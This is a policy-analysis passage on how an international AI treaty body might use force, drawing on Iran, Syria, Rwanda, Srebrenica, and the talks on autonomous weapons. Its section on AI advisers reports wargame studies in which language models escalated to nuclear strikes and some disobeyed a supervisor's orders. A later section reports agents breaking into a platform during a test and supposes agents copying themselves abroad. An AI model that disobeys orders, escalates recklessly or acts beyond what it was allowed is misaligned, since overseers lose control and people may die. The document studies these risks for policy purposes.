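Iran's leaders could treat the first campaign as a loss they would survive, but in the second they were fighting for their lives. We cannot prove from two campaigns that their different aims caused one to spread further than the other, but that is the most likely explanation. That explanation supports the ban on regime change in MIRI's draft treaty. It also suggests that the 2025 ceasefire gives little reassurance about striking a nuclear state, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use when its leaders' lives were at risk.

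### AI advisers in a crisis

Officials deciding whether to strike would probably consult AI systems, so researchers have tested how language models behave in invented crises. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. For one strike, the version of GPT-4 without safety training gave the reason that its country had nuclear weapons and should use them.

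Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national security experts in an imaginary clash between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Later models did not clearly improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

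In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower, over 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

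| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Payne's program imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more violent one. This happened to GPT-5.2 twice after it had chosen extreme steps. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks.

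Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed off after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after only 18 per cent of the uses of tactical weapons. No model made a concession, even when losing. If real governments behaved like the models, the threat in this section's opening example would leave a 7.5 per cent risk of nuclear war instead of 1 per cent.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour even more. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and lost to both rivals. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. The end date of a training run is also a deadline, so an AI adviser that seemed cautious in tests without one might recommend drastic action shortly before the run finishes.

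Payne's games always had a winner, and a nuclear strike could win one outright. A real president would face the consequences of a strike, so the results may reflect how models play to win more than how they would advise a government. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with single questions. It used 151 scenarios with different countries and wordings, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but they made nuclear threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

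Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's figures are shares of games, while the other study's are shares of individual answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, so sustained pressure from an opponent probably makes the models more aggressive.

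Jensen and colleagues also asked eight AI models how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, a decision close to the one an AI body would face. All eight mostly chose the middle option. DeepSeek chose the most forceful option more often than any other model, in 9 per cent of its answers, and Claude almost never chose it. The models do not seem inclined to recommend preventive war when asked once and without a deadline.

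The models' inconsistency is a more practical problem. When asked the same crisis question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, they recommended a nuclear option at least once and a milder option at least once. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a crisis in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

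An official who asks a model only once could mistake a chance answer for a considered judgement. A body that uses such advice should at least ask each question many times, vary the wording and show its leaders how much the answers differ.

### The school at Minab

AI is already helping armies choose targets faster. On the first day of the 2026 war, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other data, suggests targets and matches them with weapons. A strike that day destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the deaths at over 170, most of them children.

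The missile was almost certainly American, because Just Security identifies it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed these changes but nobody updated the main targeting database.

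AI's part in the mistake remains unclear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said in March that people had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war. It also suggests that an AI search of public records might have found the school. By September, officials who knew the Pentagon's inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and shortened deadlines. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

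There is better evidence that haste contributed. Three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Intercept reports that the Pentagon had also cut most of the staff at its centre for protecting civilians while it developed an AI assistant to speed up their work (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).

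Such errors predate Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But faster targeting can lead to more of them. Suppose 100 officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets. With 100 targets a day, they can spend ten officer-hours on each, but with 1,000 they can spend only one. Even if software halved the error rate, an army that struck three times as many targets would make 50% more mistakes.

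An AI body would have far fewer buildings to hit and could check each one for days. It could still repeat the mistake at Minab, because a data centre's use can change much faster than a military compound's. A data centre that trained a forbidden model in March might hold hospital records by September. If members were racing to strike before a training run ended, they would be tempted to skip the last check. Against a nuclear-armed state, a mistake like Minab would kill civilians and also raise y, because the state's leader would find it harder to hold back after children had died.

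### Making a strike less likely to start a war

Members could announce in advance what would lead them to attack, such as a training run above a certain size. The target would then know how to stay safe, and it could more easily recognise an attack on the site of that run as limited. Mueller warns that a precise red line also lets a state do anything just short of it, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce theirs. Training methods also improve, so a run just below the threshold can be dangerous a year later. Still, members can publish a threshold without the target's consent, which makes it one of the few precautions available against a nuclear-armed non-member. They should do so only if they mean to act, because a bluff would make all their later threats less credible.

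Members could also use the announcement to say what they will not attack, above all the target's leaders and nuclear weapons. This promise would directly address the fear of losing those weapons, but North Korea would have good reason to doubt it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him eight years later. The promise would be more believable if members used only a few conventional missiles and kept their bombers and troops at home, so that North Korea could see that no invasion was coming.

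Escalating in steps, from protests and sanctions to sabotage or missiles, gives the target several chances to stop, but also time to finish the training run or copy the model elsewhere. Iran's warning before it fired at the base in Qatar shows that limited blows can end a fight when both sides want it to end. In Payne's games, however, opponents usually answered escalation with more escalation. Against a nuclear state, members could use the peaceful steps fairly safely, but each violent step would again risk war.

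A hotline can stop one side from misreading a particular move. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967 President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting between Israel and Egypt were going to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*. In a similar call, an attacker could explain that its missiles were aimed at a data centre, or the target could reply that the building served hospitals. But a call helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and two months later North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls.

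Putting data centres far from cities and military bases would save lives in a strike and make the strike easier to recognise as limited. The treaty could require this of members, but non-member states would choose their own sites. Mueller points out that placing likely targets near civilians can deter an attack by making escalation more likely, so the states most likely to face a strike would have the strongest reason to build near civilians.

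If the target were North Korea, a published threshold, a believable promise to spare its leaders and weapons, and a working telephone line might together lower the risk enough for a frightened government to accept it. These measures would help less against Russia or China, which could answer a missile with a matching strike on an American or European data centre and leave the attacker to decide what to do next. The median researcher in the table would accept at most a 1.6 per cent rise in the risk of nuclear war, and it is hard to be confident that bombing Russia or China would raise the risk by no more than that.

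## How could a body respond to an attack made with AI?

If members decide not to bomb a forbidden AI project because the risk of nuclear war is too high, they may later be attacked with the weapons it produced. They would then know the danger was real and have a much stronger legal case for using force. A military response can stop an attack that is still going on, make the next one harder or punish the attacker, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened.

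Members would have to detect the attack, establish who was responsible, decide what to do, and act. How long this takes depends mostly on the weapon. People would notice a swarm of armed drones within minutes, whereas an AI-designed virus might spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack.

### A swarm of autonomous weapons

Suppose 500 drones cross a border at night and attack a member's air bases. Radar would detect the raid at once but would not show whether the drones chose their own targets. A body that limits only autonomous weapons would need to know this, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a pilot steers by radio. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons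 from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. The best evidence would probably be software from a drone that crashed without burning.

Wreckage can also identify the manufacturer, who may not be the attacker. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. UN experts later concluded that the Houthis were probably not responsible, partly because the weapons could not have flown that far from Yemen. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran in response.

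Armed force is more useful against drones than against software or a virus. Members could shoot the drones down and bomb launchers, stores and factories to prevent a second wave, but they could not call off drones already in the air. Jamming defeats many ordinary drones by cutting the pilot's radio link, but autonomous drones don't need that link.

Shooting down a swarm can also cost far more than the swarm itself. If, for illustration, each drone costs $30,000 and each defensive missile $1 million, a defender who fires one missile at each of 500 drones spends $500 million to stop $15 million worth of drones. If 10 per cent of the missiles miss, 50 drones still get through. Guns, cheap interceptor drones and concrete aircraft shelters would be a better investment, and a body could help its poorer members pay for them before any attack.

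### A cyberattack on several countries

If AI agents broke into hospitals, banks and power companies in a dozen countries, the break-ins might at first look like separate local faults. Governments would have to compare reports to recognise them as a single campaign. An international body could run a centre for comparing these reports without having any soldiers.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely stopped it within hours by registering a web address he found in its code. The program tried to contact that address before spreading and shut down if it got an answer. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, which protected everyone who had installed it. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December, and bombing Pyongyang would not have unlocked the computers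 in hospitals or elsewhere. AI agents would be harder to stop than WannaCry if they could rewrite their own code whenever a defender blocked it.

States have occasionally responded to a cyberattack with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though by its own account it had already blocked their attack by technical means. Israel also knew where the hackers worked and was already exchanging fire with Hamas. AI agents could run on rented machines in Frankfurt, Singapore and Virginia whose owners knew nothing about the attack, so bombing those machines would mean striking the territory of other members.

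Disconnecting the attacker would usually work better. The owners of any machines the attacker rented could close its accounts. If the agents relied on an AI company's model over the internet, the company could cut off their access. If the attacker had its own copy of an openly available model, the company could do nothing, and victims would have to isolate their systems and run them by hand. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. A country whose power company has dismissed such engineers, or never trained them, would have a much longer blackout.

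### A biological attack

Doctors might mistake an engineered virus for a natural one. If cases double every four days, health services that notice the virus 12 days sooner face an eighth as many cases. Regular genetic testing of sewage and of patients with unexplained illnesses could help them notice it sooner.

Genetic analysis may show that somebody altered the virus, but it would rarely show who, and it would not show whether they had used AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate suspected use of biological weapons, but they need access to the places and people involved.

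If an attacker used AI to design and release a virus, soldiers could seize the laboratory that made it, secure any remaining virus and protect vaccine deliveries. Bombing the laboratory would probably destroy the evidence and might release any pathogens inside. Armed forces could not recall a virus that was already circulating, and tests, masks and vaccines would save far more lives than retaliation. Before an attack, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences, and AI companies can refuse to help design a pathogen.

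The threat of retaliation might still discourage a government from starting an epidemic, though a government already has a strong reason not to, because the virus could spread back to its own people. The people most likely to release a virus may be those who don't care about that risk, and they would be hard to deter with missiles.

### Naming the attacker

Retaliation, sanctions and trials all require members to know who carried out the attack. Governments sometimes know this privately within days, but public findings have often taken much longer.

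| Attack | Who made the public finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | FBI | Almost 7 years |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | United States | 7 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Britain and the United States | Almost 8 months |
| Sarin at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, April 2017 | Joint UN and chemical weapons inspectors | Almost 7 months |
| Chlorine at Douma, Syria, April 2018 | Chemical weapons inspectors | Almost 5 years |

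NotPetya was destructive software that spread around the world from a Ukrainian accounting program. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian armed forces.

AI could make attacks harder to attribute by making false clues easier to plant. In an example with invented figures, members suspect countries A and B equally, and the attacking software contains a quirk typical of A's hackers. The chance of finding the quirk is 60 per cent if A did it but only 5 per cent if B did, because imitating A takes skill. Given the clue, the probability that A did it is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent. If AI makes imitation easy, so that the 5 per cent rises to 30, that probability falls to 67 per cent. Investigators would then have to rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a captured operator or a trail of payments.

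Good records would also help. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, wants states to keep an inventory of their military AI, including every version, update and supplier. She also proposes contact points through which governments could tell whether an incident was an accident, a malfunction or a deliberate attack. Most states will buy their military AI from abroad, so a country's drones might attack a neighbour because a foreign company sent them a faulty update. The country could use its records to show this, which could prevent a war. But a guilty government could alter its records, and a non-member state would not have to show them to anyone. The body could partly solve the first problem by holding sealed copies of its members' records.

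### Chemical weapons in Syria

The response to Syria's use of chemical weapons is the fullest precedent for all four steps. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's protector, then agreed with the United States that Syria should join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. By the following summer Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force probably achieved more than any later strike on Syria, but disarmament also required Russian cooperation and inspectors.

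Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. At first, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to name those responsible. By October 2016 the team had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017.

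On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within about a day. The joint team blamed the Syrian government that October, but Russia vetoed extending the team's mandate three times that autumn, and the team closed.

A year after Khan Shaykhun, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new team of investigators. On 14 April 2018, as OPCW inspectors were arriving in Syria, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW did not publicly blame the Syrian air force until January 2023.

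The strike of 2017 did not deter the attack on Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the larger strike of 2018, and the strike may have contributed to this. But the government was winning the war and had just recaptured the rebel suburbs around Damascus, so it had less reason to use chlorine. When the government fell in December 2024, much of its chemical programme was still undeclared. The OPCW has since estimated that there may be more than 100 sites to check.

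The most useful precedent for an AI body may be the OPCW's vote in June 2018, when members decided by 82 to 24 that the organisation could name perpetrators itself. No country had a veto. An AI body with the same power could publish a finding even if a permanent member of the Security Council objected, and each government could then decide on its own sanctions. Identifying the attacker would probably be harder than it is for the OPCW, because an AI agent can delete its files. Sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, and investigators in Syria still needed months or years.

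### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them and require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whether or not AI designed them. Governments agree that the UN Charter applies to cyberattacks but disagree about how.

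In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments were already discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers and has 128 members. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft for three years. The 2025 version, *Rolling text*, covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. It would ban their use if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit their effects. Under the draft, commanders should also limit the types of targets and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off in time.

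The draft provides for no international enforcement, such as inspectors, outside investigations or sanctions. Each state would suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction and investigate its own incidents, including any suspicious drone attack it launched.

A later draft would have helped investigators a little by requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed these requirements, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the draft did not ban weapons that target people.

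American and Russian diplomats weakened that text on the last day of the September session, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. They got two requirements removed, that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair called this "monumental", while Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. The chair's summary of the contents mentions national responsibility and accountability but no inspections or penalties.

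*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) calls even the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The convention's members met in November to decide whether to begin them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed doing so, and a clear majority supported a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called for members to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both the prohibitions and the word "negotiate" had been removed. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published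 by KSL, reports the same outcome. Members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty.

Three days later the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon should put warfare beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Russia and the United States can each veto a Council resolution. They can also block decisions under the convention, as can any of its 128 members, because it works by consensus. Washington's objection goes beyond weapons. *Global, selective, or both?* quotes Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, who told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

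Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules must now negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Both treaties banned the weapons outright, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably begin without the countries that lead in making them, and it would have no way to respond to an attack by one of those countries.

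### Attacks with no state behind them

When a criminal gang carries out an attack and the government wants to catch the attackers, an international body can best help by sharing evidence and expertise with the police. Members could not bomb a capital in response to a gang's attack. After the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, Japanese police raided its buildings and arrested its leaders. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but its scientists had made mistakes that AI advice might help a similar group avoid.

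The case for armed force is stronger against a group that controls territory. In early 2016 American special forces captured a man who had worked on the Islamic State's chemical weapons. The United States used what he told them to choose targets for air strikes, so capturing him was more valuable than killing him would have been.

The ICRC warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Members could try to intercept the parts for these weapons. *Global, selective, or both?* cites the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which a smaller group of states cooperates to stop suspicious shipments, as a supplement to the nearly universal Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Interception could work for warheads and specialised sensors, but hardly for software that anyone can download.

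A government might also arm a group so that it could deny responsibility. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming, training and financing Nicaragua's Contra rebels did not in itself make the United States responsible for all their abuses. To blame a government for a group's drone attack, members would normally need evidence that it had directed or controlled the operation. The drones' update records might again provide such evidence.

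AI agents may carry out an attack that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. No foreign government directed the attack, and an army would not have helped.

Deterrence would have to work on the people who build and run an AI agent, because the threat of losing a city would not deter the agent itself. Fines, lawsuits or the loss of a licence might persuade a company to supervise its agents properly. If agents had already copied themselves to machines in 40 countries, all 40 governments would have to order a shutdown at nearly the same time. An international body with agreed emergency procedures would be well placed to coordinate that. A non-member state that refused to cooperate could leave some copies running, though members could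 block traffic from its networks while they negotiated.

### Should the body have military AI of its own?

The best argument for an automated response is speed. If 500 drones arrive over five minutes, defenders have an average of 0.6 seconds for each, which is too little for a person to approve every shot. Warships have dealt with this problem for decades. The American Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. AI agents in a computer network could also do a great deal of damage while a human analyst was reading the first alert.

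The body would also need expertise, because its inspectors could hardly recognise a forbidden weapon, or test a defence against it, if they had never seen one work. Even the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons would have let states keep a minimum number of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Bengio's proposed laboratories would do similar work on defence against rogue AI.

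On the other side, an agency that told others to give up AI weapons while building its own would look hypocritical, and non-member states would use this as an excuse to keep theirs. It would also depend on American or Chinese companies for the best models, so either government might be able to cut it off. Its weapons could leak, as did the US National Security Agency hacking tool that later helped WannaCry spread. And if the body's AI became better than everyone else's, states would have the same reason to fear it that Koravin gave for fearing an international army.

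These objections are much weaker for defence than for retaliation. A system that finds intruders in a hospital's network or shoots down drones over an air base threatens few people outside that network or base, and members could own the equipment while the body tested it and set common standards. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. That rule would cover an armed drone on its way to an air base but not a data centre, which is a civilian building unless somebody uses it for war.

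Retaliation rarely has to happen at machine speed. When members need weeks or months to establish who attacked them, an AI that picks targets in seconds saves almost no time. It could also choose targets badly, and it could escalate the conflict, as language models have done in simulated crises. The body could therefore automate much of its defence but leave every decision to strike back to people.

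Cyber defence makes that line hard to keep. Software that removes an intruder from a member's network can often trace it to the machine that sent it and disable that machine too. The machine may be the attacker's own, or one the attacker has hijacked at a hospital in a third country. A sensible rule would let the software act alone only inside networks whose owners had agreed to it, and require a person's approval before it acted elsewhere. The delay would sometimes let the attacker escape, but the body would be less likely to shut down a hospital by mistake.

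## What has collective force done against genocide and great-power war?

Rules for defensive software would not help people whom an army has already surrounded. Supporters of an armed international body usually want it to stop genocides and world wars too, whatever weapons the attackers use. Governments have tried collectively to prevent both since 1919, so there are past cases to learn from, although none involved advanced AI. The two pose very different military problems. Most genocides happen inside one country, and the killers are often militias or a fairly weak army, whereas a great-power war is fought between the world's strongest armies.

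### What states have promised

The United Nations' *Genocide Convention* of 1948 commits its parties to prevent and punish genocide, in peace or in war. It defines genocide as killing and certain other acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Intent is hard to prove while the killing continues, and governments that do not want to act can spend weeks disputing whether it is genocide.

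The Genocide Convention contains little detail on how to prevent genocide. Article VIII lets any party ask UN bodies to take whatever action those bodies "consider appropriate", which in practice leaves the use of force to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice made the duty to prevent genocide more specific in 2007, when it ruled that a state must use all means reasonably available to it, that states with more influence over the killers must do more, and that Serbia had failed in this duty at Srebrenica.

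World leaders accepted a broader principle, the "responsibility to protect", in the United Nations' *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). Each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails, the others are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis". The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* explains that the reports behind this text found no basis for force except as a last resort authorised by the Council. The principle gives the Council a reason to act but does not oblige it to, and no government pledged soldiers.

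Four interventions show how much the results have varied.

| Case | Force | Mandate | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | About 2,500 UN peacekeepers, later 450 | Monitor a ceasefire, help secure the capital | Larger force approved after 6 weeks, French troops sent after 11 | 500,000 to 800,000 dead |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | About 600 Dutch peacekeepers in January, fewer by July | Deter attacks on a "safe area" | Already there, but heavy bombing came 7 weeks after the town fell | More than 8,000 dead |
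| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO aircraft | None from the Security Council | 13 months after the fighting began | Serbian forces left after 78 days, having first expelled much of the population |
| Libya, 2011 | Aircraft of NATO and its partners | Protect civilians, without an occupation | 2 days after the Council's vote | Benghazi spared, government overthrown, later civil war |

### Could 5,000 soldiers have saved Rwanda?

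On 6 April 1994, the plane carrying Rwanda's president was shot down. Within hours, extremists from the Hutu majority began killing members of the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutu. The UN had peacekeepers in the country to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and mainly Tutsi rebels. The two sides had asked for 4,260 troops and got about 2,500. A 1999 UN inquiry found that the Security Council had left the recovery of illegal weapons out of the peacekeepers' mandate. Their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, asked headquarters for rules that would let them use force against ethnic killings, but he never got a formal answer.

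In January an informant had told Dallaire that a militia planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Soldiers murdered ten Belgians on the first day of the genocide, and Belgium withdrew. On 21 April the Council voted to cut the mission to 270 people, though about 450 stayed. Ingvar Carlsson, who chaired the inquiry, said it would "always be difficult to explain" why the UN reduced its force once the genocide had started (United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999)).

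Dallaire has always maintained that about 5,000 soldiers with the right mandate could have prevented most of the killing. A panel of senior officers examined this claim in 1997. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil, 1998) drew on their discussions and concluded that a modern force of that size, mostly from one country, could have greatly changed the outcome if it had arrived between 7 and 21 April. Under Dallaire's plan, two of the force's five battalions would fly into the capital, Kigali, and secure it while special forces silenced the extremists' radio stations. A third would enter from Uganda and drive south through the east of the country. The last two would secure the north-west and west, and the force would then move south.

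Some of the officers wanted to land everywhere at once and stop all fighting, including the rebels' advance. They doubted that a soldier at a roadblock could tell genocide from civil war, and thought a force that fought only the killers would look like an ally of the rebels. But they agreed that about 5,000 troops would be enough. What happened in Rwanda gives their judgment some support. The 450 peacekeepers who stayed protected thousands of people in Kigali, and the French troops who arrived in June met no serious opposition.

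Kuperman argues in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that the troops would have come too late. By his estimate, about half of the 500,000 Tutsi victims were dead by 21 April. He also thinks 5,000 soldiers would have been too few. They could have spared only 1,000 for Kigali, or three for every thousand residents, while policing a society in violent disorder has usually taken 10 to 20 per thousand.

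His larger force would have had 13,500 troops and 26,550 tons of equipment. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift to a landlocked country with few airfields would have taken 33 days, or about 40 with the delays at each end. Advance units could have seized Kigali's airport in four days and policed the city within two weeks. In the countryside, where most Tutsi lived, troops would have stopped the large massacres only in the fourth or fifth week. This would have saved about 125,000 people, a quarter of those who died.

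Kuperman assumes an order to intervene on 20 April because he believes President Clinton could not have known about a nationwide genocide before then. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replies that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal programme had murdered Rwanda's legitimate authorities. She may well be right, but on Kuperman's figures the date of the order mattered less than the distance from American bases. If Clinton had given the order on 8 April, the troops would have stopped the rural massacres between about 3 and 13 May. Only some 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April, compared with the 275,000 survivors in Kuperman's scenario, so the earlier order would have saved at most about 25,000 more people in the countryside.

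The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kuperman accepts that 5,000 well-equipped troops in Kigali before April would have had a good chance of averting the genocide, because there would have been 16 of them for every thousand residents. Belgium asked for reinforcements in January and February, but the United States and Britain blocked the request. Even on Kuperman's pessimistic estimate, a late intervention would have saved as many people as live in a fair-sized city.

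### A safe area that nobody defended

In 1993 the Security Council declared six places in Bosnia "safe areas", including Srebrenica, a mostly Muslim town that Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded. UN commanders estimated that they needed about 34,000 more troops to be strong enough to deter attacks. The Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, and at first none of the countries that had sponsored the plan offered any troops. According to the UN report on the later massacre at Srebrenica, officials in New York told the commanders that the peacekeepers would deter attacks mainly by being present.

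According to the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999), the Dutch battalion that took over in Srebrenica in January 1995 had about 600 people there, roughly 300 of them infantry. The Serbs cut off its fuel and fresh food, and they stopped soldiers from returning from leave, which left it about 150 people short by late June. When the attack came in July, 150 fighting men faced 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery. The Dutch fired warning shots but never aimed at the attackers. Their commander asked repeatedly for air support, but some of his requests may never have reached his superiors.

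The UN's leaders were reluctant to bomb because they thought it would make the UN a party to the war, disrupt aid deliveries and expose their own troops to reprisals. The fear of reprisals was reasonable, because the Serbs had taken peacekeepers hostage that spring. Having a small force on the ground therefore made it harder to use the aircraft that were supposed to protect it.

NATO began bombing in earnest on 30 August and flew more than 3,000 sorties against over 60 targets. The war ended that autumn, but the bombing was only part of the reason. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were advancing at the same time, and by 22 September the Serbs' share of Bosnia had fallen from about 70 to 49 per cent. The last phase of the war also displaced some 90,000 Serbs.

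### Kosovo and Libya

In October 1998 the threat of air strikes persuaded Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to promise to withdraw forces from Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province where they were fighting separatists. The violence resumed within months. On 24 March 1999 NATO went to war without the Security Council's backing and over Russia's objections, as DW's *NATO intervention against Serbia* reports. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* reports that the alliance flew more than 38,000 sorties in 78 days with no allied deaths.

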